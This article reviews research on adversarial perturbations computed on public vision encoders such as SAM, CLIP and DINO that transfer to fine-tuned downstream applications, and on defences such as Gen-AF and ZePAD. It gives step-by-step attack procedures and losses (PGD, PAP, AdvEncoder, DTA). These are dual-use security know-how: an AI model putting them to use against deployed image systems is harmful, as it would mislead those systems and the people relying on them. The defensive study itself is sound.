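# Adversarial attacks that transfer from a shared vision encoder to the applications built on it

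## How many applications come to share one encoder and its weaknesses

Many separate image applications are built on the same vision encoder, a large neural network that one company or laboratory trained and published. An attacker can download the encoder too and, using only that copy, compute a change to a photograph that causes errors in applications built on it, including private ones. The change is often too faint for a person to notice. When an adversarial attack computed on one model also works on another, researchers call this "transfer". How well an attack transfers depends on how closely the finished application still resembles the public encoder and on which parts of the encoder's output the application uses.

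### Encoders, features and heads

An encoder is a large pre-trained network that turns an image into a list of numbers called features. Individual features rarely have a meaning a person could name, but images with similar content tend to have similar features. A head is a smaller component that turns the features into a task's output, such as a class label, a mask of an object's pixels, or a depth map giving the distance at each pixel. An encoder and a head together make a downstream model. The encoder f maps an image x to features z = f(x), and the head g maps those features to the output g(f(x)). Two downstream models built on the same encoder share f but have different heads g.

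Three public encoders recur in research on these attacks. One belongs to Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines objects in pictures. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes SAM's three parts: an image encoder, a lightweight prompt encoder that converts the user's prompt, such as a click or a box, into numbers, and a lightweight mask decoder that combines the outputs of both encoders into a mask. Developers have adapted SAM to medical scans, camouflaged objects and overhead imagery, among other uses.

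CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. OpenAI trained both on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, so that the features of an image resemble those of its own text and differ from those of other texts. *10 Security and Privacy Problems in Large Foundation Models* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) explains that this allows a developer to build a classifier without any labelled images. The developer encodes a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" for each class, encodes the image, and picks the phrase whose features are closest to the image's.

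DINOv2, also from Meta, learns from images without text or labels. During training, one copy of the network learns to match the output of another copy and to fill in hidden patches of the image. Its versions range from 21 million parameters and 384 output features to about 1.1 billion parameters and 1,536 features, according to Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*.

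### Ways of reusing an encoder

Training a good encoder takes far more data and computation than reusing one. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018) report in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* that training Google's InceptionV3, a popular image model of the 2010s, took two weeks on eight graphics processors and about 1.28 million labelled images. They built a recogniser for 65 faces from ten pictures per person. It reached 93.47% accuracy when they started from a public face-recognition network, but the same architecture with random starting weights did about as well as guessing. Builders of large models also have a reason to want sharing, because they need many uses of a model to recover its cost, according to *Picking on the Same Person* (2022).

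Methods of reusing a public encoder differ in how much of it they change. A developer can freeze the encoder, keeping every weight as published, and train only a head, often one or a few simple layers. Developers can also keep the published weights and add small trainable modules, such as adapters or LoRA (low-rank adaptation). An adapter is an extra layer placed between the frozen ones. LoRA adds the product of two narrow matrices, B and A, to a layer's weight matrix W, so the layer computes with W + BA, and training changes only B and A. Another option is to freeze the early layers and retrain the later ones. Full fine-tuning starts from the published weights and adjusts all of them.

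Xia and colleagues describe the standard way to adapt SAM as fine-tuning the image encoder while training the prompt encoder and mask decoder from scratch. Whether an application fine-tunes the image encoder or keeps it frozen matters a lot to an attacker, because the publicly available encoder is identical to a frozen one but only approximates a fine-tuned one.

### Adversarial perturbations and how an attacker computes them

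An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a model err. The attacker's budget, ε (epsilon), is the most that any pixel value may change. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the range. Pulfer and colleagues note that random noise and JPEG compression usually don't change a classifier's output, but that classifiers still fail on computed changes of low amplitude.

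Attackers who cannot inspect a model can compute a perturbation on another model, called the surrogate, and send the altered image to the target. This is a transfer attack, and in principle it needs no queries to the target. The alternative is to query the target repeatedly and adjust the image based on its outputs, which can take thousands of queries and is therefore slow and easy to notice. A universal perturbation is a fixed pattern that causes errors when added to many different images, so the attacker computes it only once. Researchers measure the damage by comparing a model's clean accuracy, on unaltered images, with its robust accuracy, on attacked ones.

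Most of the attacks on shared encoders build on projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker chooses a loss, a number that measures how far the model's behaviour has departed from normal, and raises it in small steps:

1. Start from the original image, commonly with a little random noise added.
2. Run the altered image through the surrogate and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives, for every pixel value, the direction that increases the loss and how steeply.
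4. Move every pixel value by a small fixed step α in that direction, using only the sign of the gradient.
5. Project back: wherever the total change exceeds ε, cut it back to ε, and keep all values within the valid range for an image.
6. Repeat from step 2, typically some tens of times.

With δ for the perturbation, one round reads

δ(t+1) = clip[ δ(t) + α · sign(∇ loss) ]

where "clip" stands for the cutting back in step 5. Pulfer and colleagues, for example, ran 50 steps with a budget of 8/255. A widely used variant, MI-FGSM (momentum iterative fast gradient sign method), steps along a running sum of past gradients, which steadies the direction and often helps the result transfer to other models.

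### A loss on outputs and a loss on features

The loop above works with any loss, but the choice of loss determines which systems the perturbation can affect. The traditional loss is computed from the task's output. For a classifier, it can be the probability of the original class minus the highest probability of any other class, and the label changes once this difference falls below zero. The attacker needs both the encoder and the head g to compute this loss, and the resulting image may have no effect on a model with a different head.

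The other kind of loss uses only the encoder's features, with no head, label or task. The attacker maximises the distance between the features of the altered and the original image, ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖, or reduces some measure of their similarity. Such an attack is called downstream-agnostic, or "task-agnostic" in some papers.

A simple inequality links the two:

‖g(f(x + δ)) − g(f(x))‖ ≤ C · ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖

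Here C is the head's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the head can magnify a difference between two lists of features. The inequality gives only an upper bound on how much the output changes. If C is moderate and the features barely change, the output barely changes either, but a large change in the features can cause a large error without always doing so.

A toy encoder with four pixels and two features makes this concrete. Let

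z₁ = x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄.

The input (0.6, 0.3, 0.4, 0.2) gives z₁ = 0.3 and z₂ = 0.5. Suppose the attacker wants to lower z₁ and can change each pixel by at most 0.1. The gradient of z₁ is (1, 1, −1, −1), so each PGD step lowers the first two pixels and raises the last two. With a step of 0.04 and no random start, z₁ falls to 0.14 and then to −0.02. A third step would bring the total change to 0.12 per pixel, so the projection cuts it back to 0.1. The attack ends at (0.5, 0.2, 0.5, 0.3), where z₁ is −0.1 and z₂ is still 0.5.

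Now attach three heads. A classifier that reads the sign of z₁ flips from positive to negative. A depth head that computes 2z₁ + z₂ falls from 1.1 to 0.3. A head that reads only z₂ gives exactly the same output as before. The features moved by a distance of 0.4, and no other change within the budget could have moved them further. There is a second change of equal size, though. Altering the pixels by (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1, +0.1) leaves z₁ alone and lowers z₂ to 0.1:

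| | Original image | Change that lowers z₁ | Change that lowers z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features (z₁, z₂) | (0.3, 0.5) | (−0.1, 0.5) | (0.3, 0.1) |
| Classifier, sign of z₁ | positive | negative | positive |
| Depth head, 2z₁ + z₂ | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Head that reads only z₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

An attacker who maximises feature distance has no reason to prefer one of these changes to the other, but the choice determines which head fails. The ceiling holds in every case. The depth head has C = √5, or about 2.24, so a feature shift of 0.4 can move its output by at most 0.89, and the first change moves it by 0.8. The head that reads only z₂ has a ceiling of 0.4, and the first change does not move its output.

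An attack on a shared encoder therefore need not make every head fail. But real encoders output hundreds of features, and a perturbation usually disturbs many of them together, so a head is probably less likely to be completely unaffected than in a toy example with two features. Researchers still have to measure how much each head's performance drops, task by task.

### The single point of failure

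*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) raised the general concern about shared models before most of the attacks appeared. It introduced the term "foundation model" for any model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks, with CLIP among the examples. It also described a trend called homogenization. Machine learning first led different applications to share learning algorithms, deep learning then led them to share network architectures, and foundation models now lead them to share the trained model itself. Any improvement in the shared model can benefit everything built on it, and any defect can spread the same way. The security chapter compares the foundation model to an operating system and calls it a potential "single point of failure" for the applications derived from it. The chapter cautiously suggests that an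 adversarial perturbation that makes the foundation model output very different features "could more easily transfer" to adapted applications.

Jia and colleagues drew the same comparison with an operating system in a survey of security problems for encoders trained by self-supervised learning (on data without human labels), and judged several of those problems largely unexplored at the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a later official assessment, warns that a single vulnerability in a widely used model can cause failures in several sectors at once. It adds that separately developed models may share weaknesses because they come to process information in similar ways. The report covers general-purpose AI as a whole, so it supports the general argument more than any claim about vision encoders.

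Bommasani and colleagues observed that a shared model can also help security by acting as a "choke point", because its provider can spend far more on protection than any single application could. The applications may inherit that protection, since there is evidence that robustness can survive adaptation to new tasks. The main tool is adversarial training, in which developers train or fine-tune a model on attacked images so that it learns to resist them. Jia and colleagues cite studies in which classifiers built on adversarially trained encoders were much more robust than those built on ordinary encoders. Whether sharing an encoder helps or harms security therefore depends on how robust the encoder is. The popular encoders of 2021 were not robust, and scale alone had done little to improve resistance to worst-case perturbations.

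An attacker can attack a shared encoder by altering either the images that go into it or the encoder itself. Security researchers call the first method evasion. It leaves the encoder's weights as the developer intended, but requires a copy of the encoder and some means of getting altered images to the victim. In the second method, the attacker tampers with the encoder's training data or weights before developers adopt it, usually to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input carries a chosen trigger. Obtaining the encoder from its original publisher and checking that the file is authentic helps protect against weights altered after release. It does not protect against altered images, because they work on the authentic file.

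### Early evidence from transfer learning

Three years before the term foundation model existed, Wang and colleagues had tested the evasion half of the argument on ordinary image classifiers. They assumed an attacker who has the public model's weights but cannot see the weights or training data of the downstream model. The attacker takes a source image, say a photograph of one person, and a target image of another. The attack then looks for an altered source image x′ that solves

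minimise ‖T(x′) − T(target)‖, subject to d(x′, source) < P

where T gives the internal values at a chosen layer of the public model and P is the budget. Their d measures structural change as a person would perceive it, on a scale from 0 to 1, so these budgets do not compare directly with a limit such as 8/255.

Each layer receives only the previous layer's output. If the downstream model has kept the public layers up to the chosen one, and the altered image produces the same values there as the target image, the later layers must produce the same output for both images, whatever their weights. A limited budget prevents a perfect match, so the attacker gets as close as possible. For untargeted attacks, where any wrong label will do, the researchers tried five target images and kept the closest match.

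They tested four tasks, in each case attacking the downstream model with whichever form of reuse gave the best clean accuracy:

| Task | Public model | Layers kept frozen | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | VGG-Face | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | VGG16 | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | VGG16 | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Flowers | ResNet50 | none of 50 | 1.1% | 37.25% |

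Wang and colleagues concluded that the attack's success depends strongly on how an application reuses the pretrained model. The table alone would be weak evidence for this, since the tasks and budgets change along with the number of frozen layers. The iris model was also so sensitive to noise that almost any perturbation caused some error, whichever layer the attack targeted. The results within the traffic-sign model are better evidence. The attack worked best there when it targeted layer 10, the last frozen layer, and was weaker when it targeted deeper layers, which the downstream training had changed.

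A further experiment compared the two kinds of loss. The researchers ran a strong existing attack on the public model's output and passed the resulting images to the four downstream models. Fewer than 0.3% of the images caused an error. The researchers attributed the failure to the new classification layers, whose decision boundaries are unrelated to the public model's. That explanation fits the result, but the comparison may somewhat overstate the feature attack's advantage, because the output attack came from a family of methods that look for the smallest change that fools the surrogate, which leaves little margin for fooling another model. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (2019) gives an example from outside transfer learning. An adversarial image computed on ResNet18 fooled that network but none of the others shown. After a modification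 aimed at an intermediate layer, the image fooled more of them.

The attacker also needs to know which public model the victim contains. For downstream models that retrain only the last layer, Wang and colleagues found a way to learn this from a few queries. For each candidate public model, they computed an image that drives all of that model's final features to zero. If the victim contains that model, its output reduces to the constant terms of its last layer, which are nearly uniform. Across seven downstream models, the Gini coefficient of the output, a standard measure of inequality, was below 0.058 for the right candidate and above 0.443 for wrong ones.

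The team then used the official tutorials of three machine-learning platforms to build models as a customer might, and attacked them. The attack succeeded in 96.5% of attempts on the model from Google's tutorial, 99.4% on one built with Microsoft's toolkit and 88.0% on one built with PyTorch. Google's tutorial retrained only the last layer by default. Microsoft's recommended full fine-tuning, but the researchers instead chose a different public model and retrained only its last layer, an option the toolkit offered. They did not attack real customers' systems, for ethical reasons, so the experiment shows weaknesses only in models that customers could readily have built in 2018.

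In the PyTorch case, the attack still reached 87.4% targeted success after the researchers fine-tuned the whole network, although full fine-tuning had nearly defeated it on flowers. They suspected that 25 passes over the data at a low learning rate had hardly changed the weights. The task was also easy to attack, because the model distinguished only ants from bees, so any error produced the target class. Even so, full fine-tuning is weak evidence of safety unless one knows how much the weights changed. Some developers also lack the data to retrain more of the network. With 50 training images per face instead of 90, unfreezing two more layers cut the face model's accuracy to 19.1%, while retraining only the last layer kept it at 97.69%.

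Wang and colleagues also tried defences. Randomly dropping input pixels before classification reduced targeted success on faces to 30.3%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 98.55% to 91.4%. They conceded that an attacker could include the same random dropping when computing the perturbation, which would make it an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence. Their preferred defence retrained the downstream model with an added penalty that pushed its internal values away from the public model's. This reduced targeted success to 30.87% and accuracy only to 95.69%. They saw no clear countermeasure because an attacker without the private training data could not reproduce the retrained model, but this claim rests on reasoning rather than a test with an adaptive attack. Untargeted attacks still succeeded 91.45% of the time, which is a serious gap for any system where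 any wrong answer does harm.

Later work required even less of the attacker. *Headless Horseman* (2020) attacked classifiers through the feature extractor alone, without using the classification head or knowing the victim's classes, and lowered the accuracy of a small image classifier by over 40%. *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* used only the public pre-trained model, so the attacker no longer needed an example image from the target class.

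## Universal patterns against self-supervised encoders, and defences applied during fine-tuning

The attacks of 2018 to 2020 started from public classifiers. By 2022 many developers were building on encoders trained by self-supervised learning, which output features and have no class labels for an attacker to work against. Researchers began to look for universal perturbations for these encoders, since an attacker who knows nothing about an application may not have its images. The encoders they attacked are small and old by the standards of 2026, so the success rates are mainly of historical interest, but researchers still used the same attacks to test the defences that followed.

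### Lifting the early layers

Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-Trained Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for one pattern that would keep working after someone else had fine-tuned the encoder. Their attack, known as PAP after the paper's title, relies on the fact that fine-tuning usually changes the early layers of a network least. These layers respond to simple features such as edges and textures, which most tasks need. With fₖ(x) for the output of an early layer k, the attacker solves

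maximise the average of ‖fₖ(x + δ)‖ over many images x, with no pixel of δ above ε

Ban and Dong's attack computes a universal pattern that drives the encoder's early activations as high as possible, so that the later layers presumably receive values far outside the range they learned to handle. The loss does not compare the altered image with the original. The attacker needs the encoder's weights and images from its pre-training dataset, but nothing from the downstream task. Ban and Dong tried several variants, and the strongest adds random noise to the images while computing the pattern. They reported a large improvement over earlier attacks on ten downstream tasks.

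Wang and colleagues had already transferred perturbations made for single images to fine-tuned models in 2018. *Data-Free Adversarial Perturbations for Practical Black-Box Attack* (2020) proposed that each output of a fine-tuned classifier is roughly a weighted sum of the public model's outputs, so a perturbation that misleads the public model will probably mislead the fine-tuned one too.

*Downstream Transfer Attack* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives detailed figures on how much of PAP's effect survives fine-tuning. The researchers reran PAP on ten image-classification datasets with a budget of 10/255. They used ViT-Base, a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches, represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token, and passes the tokens through a stack of 12 identical layers. They compared three ways of pre-training it. MAE (masked autoencoder) learns to reconstruct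 hidden patches, DINO is the predecessor of DINOv2, and AugReg uses ordinary labelled images. They then adapted each encoder with full fine-tuning, LoRA, or AdaptFormer (a type of adapter).

| Pre-training | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 94.74% | 95.39% | 95.01% |
| AugReg | 34.39% | 45.63% | 47.83% |
| DINO | 23.02% | 48.65% | 56.65% |

*PAP's attack success rate, averaged over ten datasets*

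PAP succeeded against nearly every model built on the MAE encoder, however the developer had adapted it. It was much weaker on the other two encoders, where full fine-tuning removed more of the effect than the two methods that leave the public weights in place. In an extreme case, PAP's success rate against the DINO encoder on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, was 87.40% after LoRA and 5.38% after full fine-tuning. The low figures also overstate PAP's effect, because Zheng and colleagues counted every wrong answer on the attacked test set as a success, including images the model would have misclassified anyway. PAP's 4.17% on the fully fine-tuned DINO model for STL10, a set of photographs in ten classes, may therefore be little more than the model's normal error rate.

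### A generator that changes texture

PAP's attacker needs images from the pre-training dataset, which an outsider may not have. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) removes this requirement with an attack called AdvEncoder. Its attacker has the public encoder and an unrelated collection of images, the surrogate dataset, but does not know the pre-training data, the downstream data or the task. The attacker trains a generator network to turn a fixed block of random noise into one perturbation δ that can be added to any image.

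Training adjusts the generator to minimise a sum of three losses:

L = L_adv + 5 · L_hfc + L_q

The first loss works on the encoder's features. With x′ for the altered image, S for cosine similarity (which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction) and τ for a constant,

L_adv = log [ exp(S(f(x′), f(x)) / τ) / Σ exp(S(f(x′), f(xⱼ)) / τ) ]

where the sum runs over other images xⱼ. Minimising it moves the features of the altered image away from those of its own original and towards those of other images.

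The second loss is L_hfc = −‖H(x′) − H(x)‖, where H is a filter that keeps only the high-frequency part of an image (its fine texture and sharp edges). Minimising this loss maximises the change in texture. Zhou and colleagues chose texture because neural networks depend on it heavily, so changing it partly replaces the guidance that class labels would give the attacker. The third loss, L_q = ‖x′ − x‖, keeps the perturbation small, and the attacker also clips δ to the budget after each update.

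Plots of the encoder's features suggest why an attack must move an image's features a long way. An older universal attack moved images out of their original class in the encoder's feature space, but the downstream model still classified them correctly because fine-tuning had moved the boundaries between classes. AdvEncoder's altered images formed their own cluster, far from all the normal images.

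The experiments covered 14 training methods, each with one encoder pre-trained on CIFAR10 (small photographs in ten classes) and one on ImageNet, a much larger collection. All the encoders were ResNet18, a small convolutional network. The downstream tasks were CIFAR10, STL10, ImageNet and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. At a budget of 10/255, the average success rate per training method ranged from 61.02% to 88.35% for encoders pre-trained on CIFAR10 and from 66.88% to 83.02% for those pre-trained on ImageNet. Zhou and colleagues also tried a visible patch covering 3% of the image, in the bottom right corner, which succeeded more than 90% of the time on average.

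The paper concludes that some training methods produce more robust encoders than others, but its results do not support a stable ranking. The SupCon method produced the most vulnerable encoder after pre-training on CIFAR10 and the least vulnerable after pre-training on ImageNet. The attacker's choice of surrogate images also affected the success rate. Against an encoder pre-trained on CIFAR10 with the SimCLR method, the success rate on STL10 was 30.11% with CIFAR10 images and 58.62% with ImageNet images.

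The perturbation also damaged image retrieval, in which a system looks for pictures similar to a query. On STL10, it reduced one encoder's mean average precision, a standard score for ranked results, from 81.03% to 23.26%. The researchers reported that perturbations computed on one encoder also worked against models built on encoders with a different pre-training dataset or training method.

In a comparison on six ImageNet encoders with STL10 as the task, AdvEncoder had success rates of 53.00% to 61.67%, compared with 30.55% to 53.56% for the noise-augmented version of PAP. On the SimCLR encoder, the two attacks differed by only about two percentage points. The comparison probably puts PAP at a disadvantage, because the attacker's images came from CIFAR10 and PAP was designed to use the pre-training data.

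The evidence that AdvEncoder survives full fine-tuning is more limited than the evidence for PAP. Zhou and colleagues fully fine-tuned encoders trained with only one method, MoCo v2+, on ten classes from each of the four datasets, and showed in a chart that the attack remained effective.

### Finding the most vulnerable layers

PAP attacks early layers regardless of the encoder, which seems to explain its uneven results. Zheng and colleagues attacked each layer of their three encoders separately and found that the most vulnerable were layers 1 to 3 in MAE, 7 to 9 in DINO, and 11 and 12 in AugReg. They suggest that MAE depends more on its early layers because it learns to rebuild images step by step, while the other two methods group images by content in their deeper layers.

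Their own attack, Downstream Transfer Attack (DTA), chooses the layers for each image. It is not universal. The attacker must have the image to be altered, and computes a separate perturbation for it on the public encoder. The loss at layer k is the average cosine similarity between the tokens of the original and the altered image:

Lₖ = (1/|T|) · Σ cos( fₖ(x)ₜ , fₖ(x′)ₜ )

where T is the set of tokens. The attacker lowers this similarity by projected gradient descent. A single cosine over all the tokens joined together would compare lists of 151,296 numbers (197 tokens of 768 each), and in so many dimensions the similarities between different images tend towards the same value. Averaging over tokens mostly avoids this problem.

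For a 12-layer encoder the procedure is:

1. Attack the first layer alone. If the similarity falls below 0.25, keep the altered image and stop.
2. Otherwise start again from the original and attack layers 4 to 12 together, lowering the sum of their similarities.
3. Rank these layers and select the four with the lowest similarity.
4. Start again and attack only those four layers together. The result is the final image.

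On models fully fine-tuned for CIFAR10, attacks succeeded more often when the similarity on the public encoder was lower, whichever layer the attacker chose. An attacker can therefore estimate how well an image will transfer without testing it on the victim model.

DTA's average success rate across the three encoders and ten datasets was 93.11% after full fine-tuning, 95.22% after LoRA and 95.32% after AdaptFormer. PAP's averages were 50.72%, 63.22% and 66.50%. Almost all of the difference comes from DINO and AugReg. On the fully fine-tuned MAE models the two attacks were almost equal, at 94.77% for DTA and 94.74% for PAP, so a universal pattern can succeed as often as a separate perturbation for each image if it targets the right layers. DTA succeeded only 37.09% of the time on the DINO model fully fine-tuned for house numbers. A real attacker's averages may be somewhat lower, because the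 researchers tuned the settings of every attack and reported the best result.

Models fine-tuned from the MAE encoder for other tasks were just as vulnerable. DTA lowered a detector's mean average precision on a standard benchmark from 51.5 to 35.6. In a segmentation model, which assigns a class to every pixel, it lowered the overlap between predicted and true regions from 48.13% to 15.54%. PAP was almost as effective, lowering the two scores to 35.7 and 17.45%.

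All of these attacks are untargeted. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) aims for a chosen class. It uses a generator to make a separate perturbation for each image, so that the encoder gives the altered image the same features as a chosen "threat image". Wang and colleagues also matched features in 2018, but this paper attacks encoders from ten self-supervised methods.

### Hardening the encoder during fine-tuning

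A developer who downloads an encoder cannot change how its publisher trained it, but controls the fine-tuning. In *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) began by trying existing defences at this stage. They used traffic-sign recognition as the downstream task and attacked it with PAP and AdvEncoder, which has the same first author.

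None of the defences worked well. Distorting the input, for example with blur or compression, either left the attacks effective or made clean images hard to recognise. Pruning, which deletes the least important weights, began to weaken the attacks only after removing at least 60% of the weights, and by then clean accuracy had dropped by nearly 30%. Distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate the encoder, left the attacks' average success rate above 50%. So did adversarial training of the final layer alone, because it didn't change the encoder, which the attacker had. Adversarial training of the whole model made it more robust but considerably less accurate on clean images.

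Zhou and colleagues attribute the loss of clean accuracy to forgetting. Adversarial training on a small downstream dataset overwrites some of the valuable features the encoder learned in pre-training. Their defence, Gen-AF, is designed to change the encoder enough to resist attacks without destroying those features.

In the first of its two stages, the developer computes attacked versions of the training images by projected gradient descent and trains the whole model to classify them correctly. The encoder gets a very small learning rate and the classifier a normal one. An additional loss preserves the relations between images. For each pair of images in a batch, it computes a number w that expresses how near their features lie, once for the original images (wᶜ) and once for the attacked ones (wᵃ), and then adds up over all pairs

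wᶜ log(wᶜ/wᵃ) + (1 − wᶜ) log((1 − wᶜ)/(1 − wᵃ))

The sum is zero when the attacked images keep the same arrangement as the originals, and grows as the two arrangements diverge.

The second stage recovers clean accuracy. The developer slightly alters the weights of one layer at a time and records how much the loss on attacked images rises. Layers where the loss hardly rises contribute little to robustness, so the developer retrains only those layers, on clean images, and freezes the rest.

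The researchers tested Gen-AF on ten training methods, six downstream datasets and five universal attacks. For encoders pre-trained on CIFAR10, robust accuracy against AdvEncoder averaged between 65.35% and 87.38% over the six datasets, depending on the training method. Some individual results against PAP were much lower, including 31.34% for a DINO encoder on STL10 and 14.20% for an NNCLR encoder on ImageNet20. In other cases the hardened model was more accurate on attacked images than the ordinary model was on clean ones, for example 91.48% compared with 83.22% for one encoder on ANIMALS10, a set of animal photographs. Resistance to attacks cannot explain a result above the ordinary model's clean accuracy, so Gen-AF's longer training must also have made the model better at the task itself.

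*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) gives a less favourable account of Gen-AF, reporting that it raised robust accuracy from 35.58% to 62.28% but cut clean accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%. The drop in clean accuracy appears to come from comparing two different encoders. In Zhou and colleagues' results, the 81.99% is for a SimCLR encoder pre-trained on CIFAR10, whereas the 68.69% and 62.28% are for one pre-trained on ImageNet, with STL10 as the task. For the ImageNet encoder on STL10, Zhou and colleagues list an ordinary clean accuracy of 62.81%, and Lei and colleagues measured 66.14% clean and 46.23% robust accuracy without a defence. Gen-AF therefore slightly improved clean accuracy in this setting, whichever baseline is used.

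### Three encoders and a weighted vote

Lei and colleagues set themselves two goals. They wanted a defence that costs no clean accuracy, which they call "zero-sacrifice", and one that a developer can tune once and then use for many tasks. Their method, ZePAD, replaces the single encoder with three:

1. The developer takes two public encoders trained with different self-supervised methods. One is the encoder the developer wanted to use in the first place.
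2. The developer fine-tunes both on attacked images. The loss is the classification error plus 20 times a term of the same form as Gen-AF's loss on relations between images.
3. The developer trains a third encoder locally, using SimCLR and only clean images.
4. The developer freezes all three encoders and trains a small classification head on each.
5. For a new image, each head outputs a probability for every class. The system adds up the three lists, giving more weight to the more confident heads.

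If m is the highest probability that a head gives to any class, its confidence score is

c = m · e^(3(m − 0.5))

and its weight is c divided by the sum of the three scores. Suppose the two hardened encoders reach probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 on an attacked image, and the local one only 0.5. The scores are 2.99, 1.97 and 0.50, so the weights are 0.55, 0.36 and 0.09, and the local encoder has little influence on the decision.

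The design assumes that a network is more confident on images that resemble its training data, so the hardened encoders should dominate on attacked images and the local encoder on clean ones. The design also assumes that encoders trained with different methods share few weaknesses, so a pattern computed on one will not fool the others.

The main experiments covered 11 training methods and six datasets, with encoders pre-trained on either CIFAR10 or ImageNet. The attack was AdvEncoder at 10/255, and the baseline was the public encoder without a defence.

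| Downstream dataset | Clean, CIFAR10 encoders | Clean, ImageNet encoders | Robust, CIFAR10 encoders | Robust, ImageNet encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 93.34 → 93.57 | 69.72 → 93.18 | 22.41 → 78.27 | 14.89 → 73.37 |
| STL10 | 82.63 → 82.51 | 63.69 → 80.63 | 52.03 → 73.13 | 35.97 → 70.98 |
| ANIMALS10 | 88.52 → 98.14 | 65.99 → 98.03 | 54.22 → 88.46 | 42.95 → 87.11 |
| GTSRB | 79.18 → 94.51 | 70.10 → 94.33 | 17.22 → 74.93 | 14.22 → 70.09 |
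| ImageNet20 | 63.09 → 73.41 | 50.51 → 72.90 | 33.15 → 62.48 | 23.52 → 62.15 |
| SVHN | 66.41 → 94.59 | 65.15 → 94.35 | 13.11 → 86.97 | 12.79 → 85.84 |

*Accuracy in %, baseline → ZePAD, averaged over 11 training methods*

Robust accuracy rose by a large margin in every case. Clean accuracy usually rose too, but it fell in 10 of the 132 combinations of encoder and dataset, with small losses of at most 3.83 points. All ten involve encoders pre-trained on CIFAR10 and used for CIFAR10 or STL10, where the public encoder already suited the task. So "zero-sacrifice" describes the average result and is not a guarantee.

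### Where the clean gains come from

Most of the improvement on clean images seems to come from the local encoder and has little to do with defence. The evidence is an experiment in which Lei and colleagues removed parts of the system. They used a DINO encoder pre-trained on CIFAR10, with ANIMALS10 as the task:

| System | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Public encoder, no defence | 85.01% | 35.46% |
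| Three encoders, no adversarial fine-tuning | 90.84% | 59.40% |
| ZePAD without the local encoder | 84.51% | 72.47% |
| Full ZePAD | 91.66% | 74.71% |

Without the local encoder, clean accuracy was half a point below the baseline, while robust accuracy was only about two points lower than with the full system. The two hardened encoders thus provide nearly all the resistance to the attack but slightly reduce clean accuracy, and the local encoder more than makes up for that loss. This explanation fits the main results, in which ZePAD's clean accuracy hardly depends on whether the public encoders came from CIFAR10 or ImageNet, although the baseline's often depends on it heavily.

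Part of ZePAD's gain in clean accuracy reflects a weak baseline, because a developer could train a local encoder without any interest in security. For traffic signs and a SimCLR encoder pre-trained on CIFAR10, ZePAD raised clean accuracy from 78.61% to 94.99%. In their work on Gen-AF, Zhou and colleagues reported 94.96% for the same combination with standard training and no defence. The two teams may have trained their models differently, but in this case ZePAD did no better than an ordinary, well-trained model. On STL10 with a SimCLR encoder pre-trained on ImageNet, however, ZePAD reached 82.07%, compared with 62.81% for Zhou and colleagues' undefended model.

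Another experiment by Lei and colleagues gives a fairer comparison. Its baseline appears to combine both public encoders, since it is often more accurate than either alone. Against this baseline, ZePAD lost clean accuracy in 22 of 60 settings. On CIFAR10 it lost accuracy with all ten pairs of encoders, by 1.94 points on average and 6.25 at worst. On ImageNet20 it gained 10.32 points in the main experiment but lost 0.48 in this one. It still gained 10.65 points on traffic signs and 21.01 on house numbers.

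The promise that one round of tuning will serve many tasks holds only in part. On house numbers, robust accuracy averaged 86.97% for encoders hardened on the same task, but 59.47% for those hardened on CIFAR10. On traffic signs, it fell from 74.93% to 55.00%. The encoders hardened on CIFAR10 still did far better on both tasks than the undefended baseline. Clean accuracy rose on average in these tests, but one group of results is hard to interpret. For encoders hardened on traffic signs and then tested on CIFAR10, the paper reports a gain of 21.70 points over a baseline of 69.72%. According to the text, these encoders were pre-trained on CIFAR10, but the baseline for such encoders elsewhere in the paper is 93.34%, and 69.72% is the baseline for encoders pre-trained on ImageNet. If the text is right, ZePAD's 91.42% is a loss of about two points.

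### The price of three encoders

Running three encoders takes more time and memory than running one, though less than three times as much. On a single graphics processor, a batch of 256 small images took 0.0714 seconds with ZePAD and 0.0542 seconds without it, while memory use rose from 67 to 157 megabytes. Lei and colleagues consider this acceptable, and point out that when there are more tasks than branches, tuning once takes less computation than hardening a model separately for each task.

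Their measurements cover only the use of the finished system, with encoders as small as ResNet18. They leave out training, which includes two rounds of adversarial fine-tuning and training a new encoder from scratch. That is manageable for a ResNet18, but with an encoder of hundreds of millions of parameters, developers would have to do much of the training they avoid by downloading a public model, unless a much smaller local encoder was enough.

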